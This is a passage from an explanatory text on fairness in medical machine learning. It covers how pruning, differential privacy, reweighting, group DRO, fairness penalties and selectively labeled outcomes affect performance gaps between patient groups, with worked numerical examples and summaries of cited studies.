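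When pruning makes a model worse at detecting a rare disease, it creates a gap between patient groups only if the disease is more common in one group or harder to detect there. If the disease is equally common and equally visible in men and women, for example, pruning harms both sexes equally. Holste and colleagues did not compare results by age, sex or race, and they cite earlier work in which pruning improved fairness.

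In *Attend Who is Weak*, Jaiswal, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to outline skin lesions, then pruned it by removing 70% of its weights. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell by over 8% more for women than for men. The data contained almost equal numbers of each, so a shortage of images cannot explain the difference. Patients aged 30 or under made up 24% of the data but 32% of the images that pruning affected most.

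The team used pruning to find difficult training images, which it then emphasized in further training, and did not intend to use the pruned network. Pruning at this level also reduced the average overlap with true lesions from 0.65 to 0.41. The result shows that severe pruning can harm some groups more than others, but not that moderate pruning harms women without lowering average performance. The study reports no significance tests for the demographic differences.

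### Clipping and noise in one training step

A trained model can reveal information about the patients in its training data. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone uses the model's outputs to work out whether a particular person was in the dataset, and membership alone may disclose a diagnosis. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result. The change is at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, since the factor is about 1.3 when ε is 0.29 and about 2,700 when ε is 7.89.

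Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, describe the standard method. In each training step, the computer

1. calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each patient in a small batch
2. clips it to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and C/‖gᵢ‖
3. averages the clipped gradients
4. adds random noise in proportion to C and moves the weights against the result.

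Clipping shortens only gradients longer than C, so patients whom the model fits badly lose the most influence. In the pooled-slope example, a batch of ten might contain nine majority patients, each with a gradient of 0.4, and one minority patient with a gradient of −3.6. The average is zero, so training without clipping would leave the slope at 1.2. If C is 1, clipping changes the minority patient's gradient to −1 and the average to (9 × 0.4 − 1)/10 = 0.26. The next step then lowers the slope, moving it further from the minority's true value of 3.

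Without noise, the slope would settle at about 1.06. The minority's squared error would rise from 3.24 to 3.78, while the majority's would fall from 0.04 to 0.003. The average over all patients would barely change, from 0.36 to 0.38.

A higher C would reduce this distortion but require more noise. In the example, raising C to 3.6 would avoid clipping any gradient at the fitted slope but make the noise 3.6 times as large. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't directly favor either group, but it leaves the final weights some distance from the best ones. As with pruning, this does more damage to groups with many predictions near the decision boundary. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites a proof that changes in fairness under differential privacy get smaller as predictions move further from the boundary.

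*SoftAdaClip* (2025) tests whether unequal clipping causes gaps between groups. It replaces the abrupt limit with a smooth one meant to preserve more of the relative size of patients' gradients. The tests use two intensive-care datasets and the census data on income.

### When private training widens gaps

Tran and colleagues list several earlier studies in which private training harmed some groups more than others. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect on clinical data, noting that earlier work on the question had relied on benchmark image collections. They used 193,311 radiologist-labeled chest X-rays from 45,016 patients and started from a network pretrained on other chest X-rays. The table shows the average AUROC over eight findings.

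| Patients | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |

A group's size did not determine how much AUROC it lost to privacy noise. Patients under 30 were the smallest group, but they had the best results at every level of privacy and lost the least AUROC. The researchers suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during imaging and have fewer other conditions. Women had fewer images than men but did slightly better.

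The team concluded that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. This is fair for moderate privacy, but the AUROC gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from about 0.035 without privacy to 0.042 and then 0.052. The study examined age and sex but not race. For chest X-rays, the privacy guarantee covers single images, and the average patient had more than four, so a whole patient has weaker protection than the stated ε provides for one image.

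Across the eight findings, the loss of AUROC at an ε of 7.89 had almost no correlation with the number of images showing the finding (0.06). Findings that were already hard to detect tended to lose more (correlation 0.44). Congestion lost 0.038 and fluid around the right lung lost 0.016. With only eight findings, neither correlation is precise.

The same study had less reassuring results for a network trained from scratch on 975 abdominal CT scans to detect pancreatic cancer. At an ε of 8, its AUROC was 0.993, close to the 0.997 without differential privacy. At an ε of 0.29, accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the comparison group, and 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter. Without differential privacy, both differences were below 1.5 points. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so the exact figures are uncertain.

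Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medicine and found only five that examined fairness. They report that performance and fairness are usually more stable at an ε of about 5 to 10 than at about 1. Large datasets and pretraining help, while small or varied datasets and difficult tasks make losses worse. In one study, accuracy in recognizing speech disorders fell from 99% to 88% at an ε of 0.9, and it fell more for some age groups than for others.

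This explanation fits the contrast between the X-ray and CT experiments, but these experiments differ in dataset size, pretraining, image type and task, so they can't show which condition matters most. The evidence also comes from few research groups. Tayebi Arasteh is first author of three of the five fairness studies and also co-wrote the review.

Experiments are more informative when they change one condition at a time. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares five sets of starting weights for the same network at an ε of at most 1, using 120,068 test X-rays from five collections. It reports that the kind of images used for pretraining affected the trade-off more than the pretraining method did. It also reports AUROC by sex and age band, so readers can compare how each set of starting weights affects these groups.

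### Choosing among near-equal models

Underspecification also lets developers choose a fairer model when several are equally accurate overall but have different gaps between groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work by Dai and colleagues showing that a model picked at random from a set of about equally accurate models may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one.

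The choice can improve accuracy for a minority while barely reducing it for the majority. If the minority makes up 10% of patients and overall accuracy stays the same, a gain of 9 percentage points for the minority means a loss of only 1 point for the majority. Developers should still check that a smaller gap does not come from reducing the majority's accuracy without helping the minority.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding explicit requirements to training or model selection, which need not reduce accuracy if many equally good models exist. Their kidney network without time stamps is an example. Averaging several models makes predictions more stable, but they warn that the average may not work better in a new setting than a carefully chosen single model, because it may include models that do badly there.

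This strategy works only if the developer can tell which model is fairer. Suppose 10% of the ill patients in a group are caught only by the first model and 5% only by the second. The first model's sensitivity is 5 percentage points higher, but the group would need about 230 ill patients before a 95% confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. In Adu Bonsu's study, only 31% of subgroups defined by two traits, and none defined by three, were large enough for an adequate test. The order of the subgroups in one set of patients was also almost unrelated to their order in another, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

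The more models a developer compares, the more chance can inflate the best result. If ten models all had a true sensitivity of 80% and the developer tested each on a different group of 100 ill patients, the best would appear to catch about 86% of them. Testing all the models on the same patients reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The developer should therefore choose the model on one set of patients and measure its gap on another.

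Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how random seeds affect comparisons between training methods. They assumed that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a typical value in small imaging studies. With fewer than 300 test cases, a method that scored 6 points lower than another still had more than a 5% probability of being as good or better. A 1-point difference was unreliable no matter how large the test set was.

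That uncertainty applies to claims about a training method. A hospital that keeps using one trained model only needs to know how that model performs, and a large enough test can measure this regardless of the results from other seeds. But the advantage applies only to that set of weights. Retraining with a new seed, pruning the network or adding privacy noise can change the gap, so the developer has to measure it again on the final version.

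## How averaging the loss favors larger groups

Standard training minimizes the average loss over all patients. This equals the sum of the groups' average losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the training data. If 95% of patients belong to group A and 5% to group B,

average loss = 0.95 × L(A) + 0.05 × L(B)

where L(A) and L(B) are the average losses within each group. A change to the model that lowers L(A) by 0.01 reduces the overall average as long as L(B) rises by less than 0.19, because 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.05 × 0.19. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the true outcome rises from 60% to 60.6% for everyone in A and drops from 60% to 50% for everyone in B. The average log loss still falls.

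Each group's share depends on which patients happen to be in the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the tests they have had. It notes that a group's share reflects how often clinicians ordered that combination of tests and may shift as clinical practice changes.

### When the weights matter

If one function gives both groups their lowest possible loss, it also gives the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The weights matter when the groups need different functions and the model cannot fit both, as in the pooled-slope example, where a single slope is fitted to groups with true slopes of 1 and 3. They can also matter for a more flexible model if a complexity penalty or stopping training early keeps it from learning a pattern that improves predictions for only a few patients.

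### Equal weights for every group

The simplest alternative gives each of K groups the same weight:

balanced loss = (1/K) × Σ L(g)

A patient in a group of n patients then has weight 1/(K × n). Drawing equal numbers of patients from each group for every training step has the same effect.

In the pooled-slope example, weighting the two groups equally gives each a squared slope error of 1, which raises the average over all patients from 0.36 to 1. The estimate also becomes noisier, because a few patients now have a large influence. With 900 patients in one group and 100 in the other, the slope is only as precise as one estimated from 360 equally weighted patients.

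### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares a model for the least favorable mix of patients it might meet. When the mix can vary only in the groups' shares, the least favorable one consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore looks for the model f that achieves

min over f of [max over g of L(g)]

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual algorithm. After each batch of patients, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the model using the weighted loss. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60.

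Worst-group training assumes that losses are comparable between groups, which is false when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose noise adds 4 to the majority's squared error in the pooled-slope example. With a slope of b, the majority's error is 4 + (b − 1)² and the minority's is (b − 3)². Worst-group training minimizes the larger of the two, which gives a slope of 1, where both errors equal 4. That slope is worse for the minority than the 1.2 from standard training.

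Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, avoid naming groups. The developer chooses only α, the smallest share of patients that a protected group can have. Training then minimizes

C × √(average of [loss − η]₊²) + η

where [loss − η]₊ is the amount by which a patient's loss exceeds a cut-off η, or zero if it does not. In this formula η is a cut-off that the computer adjusts during training, and C increases as α gets smaller. Only patients with losses above the cut-off influence the model. On three standard survival datasets, this approach often scored better on fairness measures than methods that used demographic traits, at some cost in accuracy.

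A patient can also have a high loss by chance. If a model correctly predicts a 2% risk of death for every patient, each death has a log loss of 3.9 and each survival has a log loss of 0.02. Training on the highest losses then concentrates on the patients who died, whichever group they belong to.

### Penalizing unequal error rates

A third approach keeps the average loss but adds a penalty for a gap between groups, for example in false negative rates (FNR):

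average loss + λ × |FNR(A) − FNR(B)|

A larger λ puts more emphasis on equality.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues explain why such penalties often fail in large neural networks. When a network makes almost no errors on its training data in either group, the penalty is close to zero. The gap between groups among new patients comes mainly from variance, which the penalty does not measure. Zietlow and colleagues recommend using separate data to estimate each group's error.

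| Method | What the developer specifies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights | Each training patient's group | Every group should count equally, whatever its size |
| Worst-group training | Each training patient's group | Losses are comparable between groups |
| Worst-group training without named groups | The smallest group size to protect | A high loss reflects a poor fit and not bad luck |
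| Penalty for unequal errors | Each training patient's group and the value of λ | The labels are sound and the training gap resembles the gap in new patients |

### The comparison on health records

Pfohl and colleagues tested weighting and worst-group methods, but not fairness penalties, on five prediction tasks.

| Records | Patients | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 212,140 | Death in the hospital, stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days |
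| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 21,139 | Death in the hospital |
| eICU (intensive care across the US) | 30,680 | Death in the hospital |

The researchers defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one trait at a time. The baseline was a neural network trained on all patients with the ordinary average loss. The alternatives were training a separate model for each group, using batches with equal numbers of patients from each group, choosing the model with the best result for its worst-performing group, and five versions of group DRO.

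Several versions of DRO were needed because log loss depends on how common an outcome is. In the Stanford data, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave everyone their age group's average risk would have a loss of about 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Unadjusted DRO would therefore concentrate on the older patients, even though the baseline model's AUROC was 0.73 in both groups. One version of DRO subtracted this unavoidable difference in loss, two adjusted for group size, and another used each group's AUROC to set the weights.

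With few exceptions, no alternative beat the baseline overall or for any group, including the worst-off. None improved on it for readmission, and in both intensive-care databases the baseline was best for every group.

Most of the exceptions concerned deaths at Stanford and were small. Balanced batches reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. Choosing models by their worst-group AUROC raised the AUROC for women by 0.007 but worsened overall calibration. DRO improved calibration only for the oldest patients. When the groups were age bands, it made predictions worse for younger patients, especially in the version that used AUROC to set the weights. With so many comparisons, chance could account for some of the improvements.

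The Stanford inputs included age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the networks were flexible, so the baseline could already fit different patterns in different groups. The weights should therefore matter little. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. They chose the network's size and learning rate for standard training and reused them for DRO, which may have put DRO at a disadvantage.

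Small group sizes also limit the conclusion. About 160 of the 8,189 Black patients at Stanford died in the hospital, and a quarter of all patients went into the test set, so a comparison would include roughly 40 of those deaths and could easily miss a useful improvement. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a particular group may require more patients from that group or more informative inputs.

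### Why different weights can give the same model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason for such results, based on a mathematical analysis. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is standard training. The analysis covers every method that minimizes a weighted average of patients' losses, including methods like group DRO that change the weights during training.

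Suppose a linear model has more parameters than there are training patients, no patient's inputs are a linear combination of the others', and training under squared loss continues until the model fits every patient exactly. Many sets of parameters fit exactly, but each training step only adds multiples of the patients' input vectors to the parameters, so training can reach just one of these sets from a given starting point. Weighting the patients' losses differently therefore changes the intermediate parameters but not the final ones.

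Zhai and colleagues extend the result to classification and to very wide neural networks, where the difference from standard training shrinks toward zero as the width grows. They also prove that regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, does not help unless it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

The theorem is most relevant to large image networks trained until they make almost no errors. It does not directly explain the results of Pfohl and colleagues, who stopped training when performance on separate data no longer improved. It doesn't apply to the pooled slope either, because one slope cannot fit both groups and the weights determine how closely it fits each.

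### Tests with better-chosen groups

More recent experiments suggest that reweighting can work if the groups capture the cause of the errors. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets that each contained a misleading pattern. In the chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading sign was a pacemaker. Fluid and a pacemaker were both present or both absent in 95% of training images of one sex and 80% of the other. The two were unrelated in the test images, and the standard model's accuracy fell from 90% to 66%.

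The table shows accuracy averaged over the four datasets and two methods, balanced sampling and group DRO. In the other datasets, another trait replaced sex and another misleading sign replaced the pacemaker.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
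| Sex, pacemaker and disease | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Reweighting by sex fails because it can only move the share of images that fit the misleading pattern between 80% and 95%. Removing the pattern requires a share of 50%, so training has to give more weight to the images that contradict it. Alloula and colleagues advise developers to look for the cause of a gap before choosing groups, and suggest that not intervening may be better if the cause is unknown.

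The researchers knew which groups to use because they had built the misleading patterns into the data. Hospitals seldom know this. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes several methods that infer groups in medical images. One, Just Train Twice, gives more weight to examples that a first model misclassified. Alloula and colleagues found that this method still depended on a good choice of groups, because developers use groups to select the final model.

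Results on other data are mixed. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports large gains in worst-group accuracy for some methods on six benchmarks, including chest X-rays, sometimes with a slight loss of overall accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests three forms of DRO that don't need group labels. On five non-medical datasets, a standard neural network averaged a worst-group score of 44.7, and the three DRO methods averaged 43.2, 45.6 and 47.8. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees averaged 46.0, so changing the type of model helped more than two of the three DRO methods did.

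*KAISEN* (2026) reports on models for 16 diseases, with patients grouped by insurance. Weighting patients and recalibrating scores by group barely changed the largest gap in error rates (0.51 before, 0.52 after). Adjusting the decision thresholds as well reduced the gap by 0.29. *FairSelect* (2026) concludes that no single method suits every clinical model.

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) report larger gains from more targeted weighting in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. To predict deaths among Black patients, for example, they made up to 19 copies of the records of Black patients who had died and trained a model to be used only for that group. Across tasks predicting death or cancer survival, sensitivity to the rarer outcome in underrepresented groups rose by up to 38.0%.

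Copying only the deaths also makes the group's risk look higher than it is. If 10% of a group died, adding one copy of each death raises the apparent rate to 18%. Afrose and colleagues recalibrated the predictions but did so on all patients together, so part of the gain may have come from overestimating the group's risk. That would have much the same effect as lowering the group's decision threshold.

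### How penalties level down

Penalizing the difference in loss between groups can make a model worse for one group without improving it for the other. Suppose group A has 95% of the patients and a loss of 0.10, while group B has a loss of 0.16 that the available inputs cannot reduce. Training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty of λ times the difference between the two groups' losses. Raising A's loss by 0.01 adds 0.0095 to the average and reduces the penalty by 0.01λ. If λ is greater than 0.95, the total therefore keeps falling until A's loss is also 0.16. If A had only 5% of the patients, this would happen for any λ above 0.05.

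Under worst-group training, neither raising nor lowering the loss in A improves the objective, because the highest loss stays at 0.16 in B. All models with a loss of 0.16 in B and no more than that in A count as equally good.

Leveling down can occur even when the worse-served group has room to improve. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a cancer-screening model that misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can catch more of these cases by flagging more Black patients, until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap in sensitivity remains, closing it requires missing more cancers among White patients, which does not help Black patients.

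Many fairness methods do both at once because they try to keep accuracy high. Changing the most uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain uncertain cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, using census and credit data. The toolkits usually report only the gap between groups, which hides the drop in performance for the better-served group. For medical imaging, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* recommends also reporting average performance and the results for each group.

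Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme result in networks that classified photographs of faces. As the penalty narrowed the gap in true positive rates, accuracy fell in every group, including the worst-served one. A model can therefore appear fairer because it has become less accurate, since random guessing produces equal error rates in all groups.

Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022) summarizes the main evidence from medical models, a study of three large datasets. The models predicted hospital deaths, long stays and readmissions, and the researchers tested three definitions of fairness. Reducing differences between groups lowered performance on multiple measures. The brief concludes that no technical solution can address unfairness without reducing accuracy. That goes beyond the evidence, because the study tested methods that minimize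 group differences, not remedies such as better labels or inputs.

### Equality when places are scarce

In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) argue that equalizing is often necessary when resources are limited. Suppose a care program has a fixed number of places and reaches 60% of the ill patients in group A but only 40% in group B. Moving places from A to B helps the worse-served group until both rates are equal. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the number of places is fixed and selecting more people from a group reduces its harm, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group always leads to equal harm. In such a program, leaving places empty to make the groups equal would be leveling down.

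Equality can still reduce the total benefit. If ten patients who lose their places each have a 90% chance of being ill and the ten who replace them have a 60% chance, the program reaches three fewer ill patients on average. Goethals and colleagues suggest that adding places for the disadvantaged group may be politically easier than taking them from others.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that lowering one group's access to a scarce resource can be justified when it gives another group access. They say this reasoning does not apply to the accuracy of cancer screening, because detecting one patient's cancer does not make another's harder to detect. The distinction is less clear in a hospital that cannot give a follow-up scan to everyone the model flags.

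### A minimum standard for every group

As an alternative to equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a limit on harm:

minimize the average loss, subject to H(g) ≤ h for every group g

H(g) is a measure of harm in group g, such as the share of cancers missed, and h is the highest acceptable level. If h is 20%, the model must detect at least 80% of cancers in each group. Making the model worse for a better-served group does not help meet this standard, unless doing so frees something another group needs.

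The developer still has to name the groups, and someone has to choose h. Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the approach on census data by adjusting a separate decision threshold for each group. In medicine, using separate thresholds raises ethical and legal questions.

A standard for missed cases also needs a limit on false alarms, since a model can avoid missing any cases by flagging everyone. If scores for ill and healthy patients are normally distributed with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.76, detecting 80% of cases means flagging about 44% of healthy patients. If the hospital cannot follow up that many people, it must relax the standard, add capacity or find inputs that better separate ill patients from healthy ones.

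## Loss estimates from patients whose outcomes are missing

Averaging the loss, reweighting it by group and limiting it within each group all require every patient's outcome, which hospitals often don't have. A biopsy result exists only if a doctor ordered a biopsy, and a death five years after surgery appears in the records only if the hospital was still following the patient. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are known only for patients selected by an earlier decision. Developers must then estimate the loss from an incomplete set of patients, and the formula they use, the loss estimator, can favor one group even if the loss function does not.

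### The loss a developer wants and the loss the data give

The developer wants the average loss over everyone on whom the hospital will use the model. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call this the target risk. The data give only the average over patients with known outcomes. If D is 1 for a patient with a known outcome and 0 for anyone else, the two averages differ by

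average loss where D = 1 − average loss over everyone = Cov(D, loss) / P(D = 1)

The covariance is zero if a patient's chance of being tested is unrelated to how well the model predicts for that patient. Otherwise the average over tested patients has a statistical bias, which more data of the same kind will not remove.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and an average loss of 0.05, and the other half have atypical symptoms and an average loss of 0.25. The target loss, averaged over all patients, is 0.15. If doctors test 80% of the typical patients and 20% of the atypical ones, the average over tested patients is 0.09.

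Missing outcomes can also hide part of a performance gap between groups. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B have typical symptoms, the true losses are 0.09 and 0.21, a gap of 0.12. Among tested patients, the losses are 0.06 and 0.15, so the gap appears to be 0.09.

Inverse probability weighting corrects the estimate by counting each tested patient in inverse proportion to the chance of being tested:

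weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ Dᵢ × lossᵢ / π(xᵢ)

Here π(xᵢ) is the probability that doctors test a patient with inputs xᵢ. Among patients with the same inputs, a share π has D = 1, and each of them counts 1/π times. The average of D/π is therefore 1, and each kind of patient makes up its true share of the weighted data. In the example, the 400 tested typical patients count 1.25 times each and the 100 tested atypical patients 5 times each. The weighted loss is (400 × 1.25 × 0.05 + 100 × 5 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.15, which is the correct value.

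### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many developers keep untested patients in the data and record them as not having the disease. The labels for the Epic sepsis model, for example, mark patients who had no culture taken as not having sepsis. The usual justification is that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of people who get tested (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*).

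In the following example, 10% of each group has the disease, testing is unrelated to disease, and the test is always right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 800 | 400 |
| Positive tests | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded rate, untested counted as healthy | 8% | 4% |
| Rate after weighting by 1/0.8 and 1/0.4 | 10% | 10% |

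Leaving out the untested patients would also give 10% in both groups, because testing is unrelated to disease here. But the remaining data would contain twice as many patients from A as from B, so A would have twice as much weight in the average loss. Inverse probability weights restore the groups' equal shares.

If untested patients count as healthy and the model can tell the groups apart, it learns a risk of 0.8r for a patient in A whose true risk is r, and 0.4r for a patient in B. The order of patients within each group stays the same, so the AUROC within each group doesn't change, but the scores are no longer calibrated. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags patients in A once their true risk reaches 12.5%, but patients in B only at 25%. It can also rank patients from different groups in the wrong order. A patient in B with a true risk of 30% gets a score of 12%, below the 16% given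 to a patient in A with a true risk of 20%.

A model that cannot distinguish the groups would learn 0.6r for everyone and flag both groups equally late. As with other flawed proxy labels, both models would look calibrated on test data labeled the same way.

### When unequal testing produces a gap

Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, in which two groups have different overall testing rates, from undertesting, in which doctors test one group less often than the other at the same level of risk. Equal testing rates do not rule out undertesting, because a sicker group should get more tests. Under this definition, each group can be undertested relative to the other, at different levels of risk.

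Chang and colleagues then ask when a model trained with untested patients counted as healthy will rank patients less accurately in one group. Even with undertesting, no gap appears if the inputs have the same distribution in both groups and the same inputs imply the same risk in each, because the inputs then don't distinguish the groups. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice, since ordinary inputs often contain proxies for race or sex.

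If inputs are distributed differently across groups but the same inputs imply the same risk in each, the ranking gap depends on which group doctors undertest. Chang and colleagues model doctors who test everyone above a risk threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. With enough data, the gap vanishes if the lower-risk group's threshold is at least as high as the higher-risk group's. It can appear if the higher-risk group has the higher threshold and doctors miss cases as a result. In simulations, the gap grew as the higher-risk group's threshold rose. When only the lower-risk group was undertested, the AUROC gap never exceeded 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.

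The third possibility is that the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men. A model that knows the patient's group can still avoid a gap if doctors weigh each group's symptoms by how well they indicate disease in that group. Doctors who look for men's typical symptoms in women would not meet this condition. In the simulations, gaps widened as the two groups' signs of disease diverged.

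These theorems assume that the inputs perfectly determine who has the disease, and they cover only ranking, so they do not rule out the calibration gap in the example above.

Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, using 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. For seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, Black patients were significantly less likely to be tested. These differences show disparate censorship but don't prove undertesting, because the comparison did not adjust for how likely each patient was to have the condition.

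### When almost nobody gets the test

If doctors decide whom to test using only recorded inputs, tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk. A flexible model trained on enough tested patients would then be right for everyone. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain that this can fail in practice because doctors often follow something close to a rule, such as testing only patients with certain symptoms. The model then has to extrapolate to the kinds of patients who are almost never tested.

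Weighting can show where too few patients were tested, but it cannot supply the missing outcomes. Suppose a group of 500 patients has a 10% disease rate and doctors test 2% of them. Each of the ten tested patients then counts 50 times. If one of them is ill, the weighted rate is 10%; if two are, it is 20%. There is a 35% chance that none is ill, which gives a rate of zero. If doctors tested 80% of the group, the estimate would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true rate.

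More generally, Chang and Wiens note that the variance of such estimates can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)), where η is the smallest distance between any patient's testing probability and 0 or 1. This factor is about 6 at η = 0.2 and 51 at η = 0.02. Capping the weights reduces the variance but biases the estimate. With a cap of 20, the average estimate in the example would be 4% instead of 10%. If doctors never test some kind of patient, those patients have no defined weight.

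A group that doctors seldom test therefore has both the greatest need for correction and the least reliable one. Chang and Wiens propose an alternative that uses pseudo-labels, which are estimated outcomes for untested patients. The method starts with a model trained on tested patients and then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the test result for each tested patient, and use the model's current prediction as the label for each untested one.
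2. Retrain the model on these labels, with an added penalty unless predicted risk multiplied by testing probability agrees with the recorded label.

The penalty lowers predictions for untested patients who resemble the people doctors usually test, since the lack of a test is some evidence that they are well. It has little effect on predictions for patients whom doctors would rarely test.

In one simulated setting, the method had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.815 for training only on tested patients and 0.657 for counting untested patients as healthy. Its performance was more similar across groups. In the worst simulation, the area between the two groups' ROC curves was 0.060, compared with 0.083 for training only on tested patients. The simulations followed the method's assumptions, which helped it. At low testing rates, no method performed similarly across groups, and at high rates,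 training only on tested patients was good enough.

The researchers also tried the method on sepsis in 5,301 intensive-care patients. About 90% had had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded outcomes as true and hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. The method reached an AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 from training on the full outcomes. However, three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, though one of them ranked patients worse than chance.

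### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting needs a model of who gets tested. Another approach uses a model m(x) of the loss itself, fitted to tested patients and then averaged over everyone. A doubly robust estimator combines them:

estimated loss = (1/n) × Σ [ m(xᵢ) + Dᵢ × (lossᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / π(xᵢ) ]

The first term predicts every patient's loss. The second uses tested patients, weighted as before, to correct the average error in those predictions. The estimate is right in large samples if either the model that predicts the losses or the model that sets the weights is right.

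In the example with typical and atypical symptoms, the true loss is 0.15. Suppose the testing probabilities are correct, but the loss model predicts 0.15 for atypical patients instead of 0.25. The predictions then average 0.10, and the correction adds 100 × 5 × 0.10/1,000 = 0.05, so the estimate is 0.15. If the loss model is right but the developer wrongly believes that doctors test half of each type, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 0.15. If both mistakes occur together, the estimate is 0.12.

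Ulichney and Coston extend this estimator to a hospital that has not yet used the model and has no outcome data. They also multiply each tested patient's weight by how common such patients are at the new hospital relative to the old one. If people over 80 make up 10% of patients at the old hospital and 20% at the new one, their weights double. The remaining bias depends on products of the component models' errors, so moderate errors in each model combine to produce a much smaller bias.

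The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded inputs, testing is unrelated to the outcome.
- The same inputs imply the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

Data can partly check the third assumption, but they cannot directly test the first two.

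Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on intensive-care data from eICU. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. With simulated outcomes, the new estimator had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for selective testing or only for the change of hospital could be clearly wrong. With real laboratory results, the model predicted a raised heart-failure marker, and the uncorrected estimate of its error was significantly lower than the new estimator's at two of the hospitals. The true error for the real results is unknown because many patients never had the test.

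When the researchers made testing depend on a variable unavailable to the estimators, every estimator became biased, and the bias grew with that variable's influence.

### Information that only the doctor had

Doctors hear a patient describe chest pain and see how ill the patient looks, but a model may receive neither piece of information. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that this missing information can reverse a model's ranking as well as add error.

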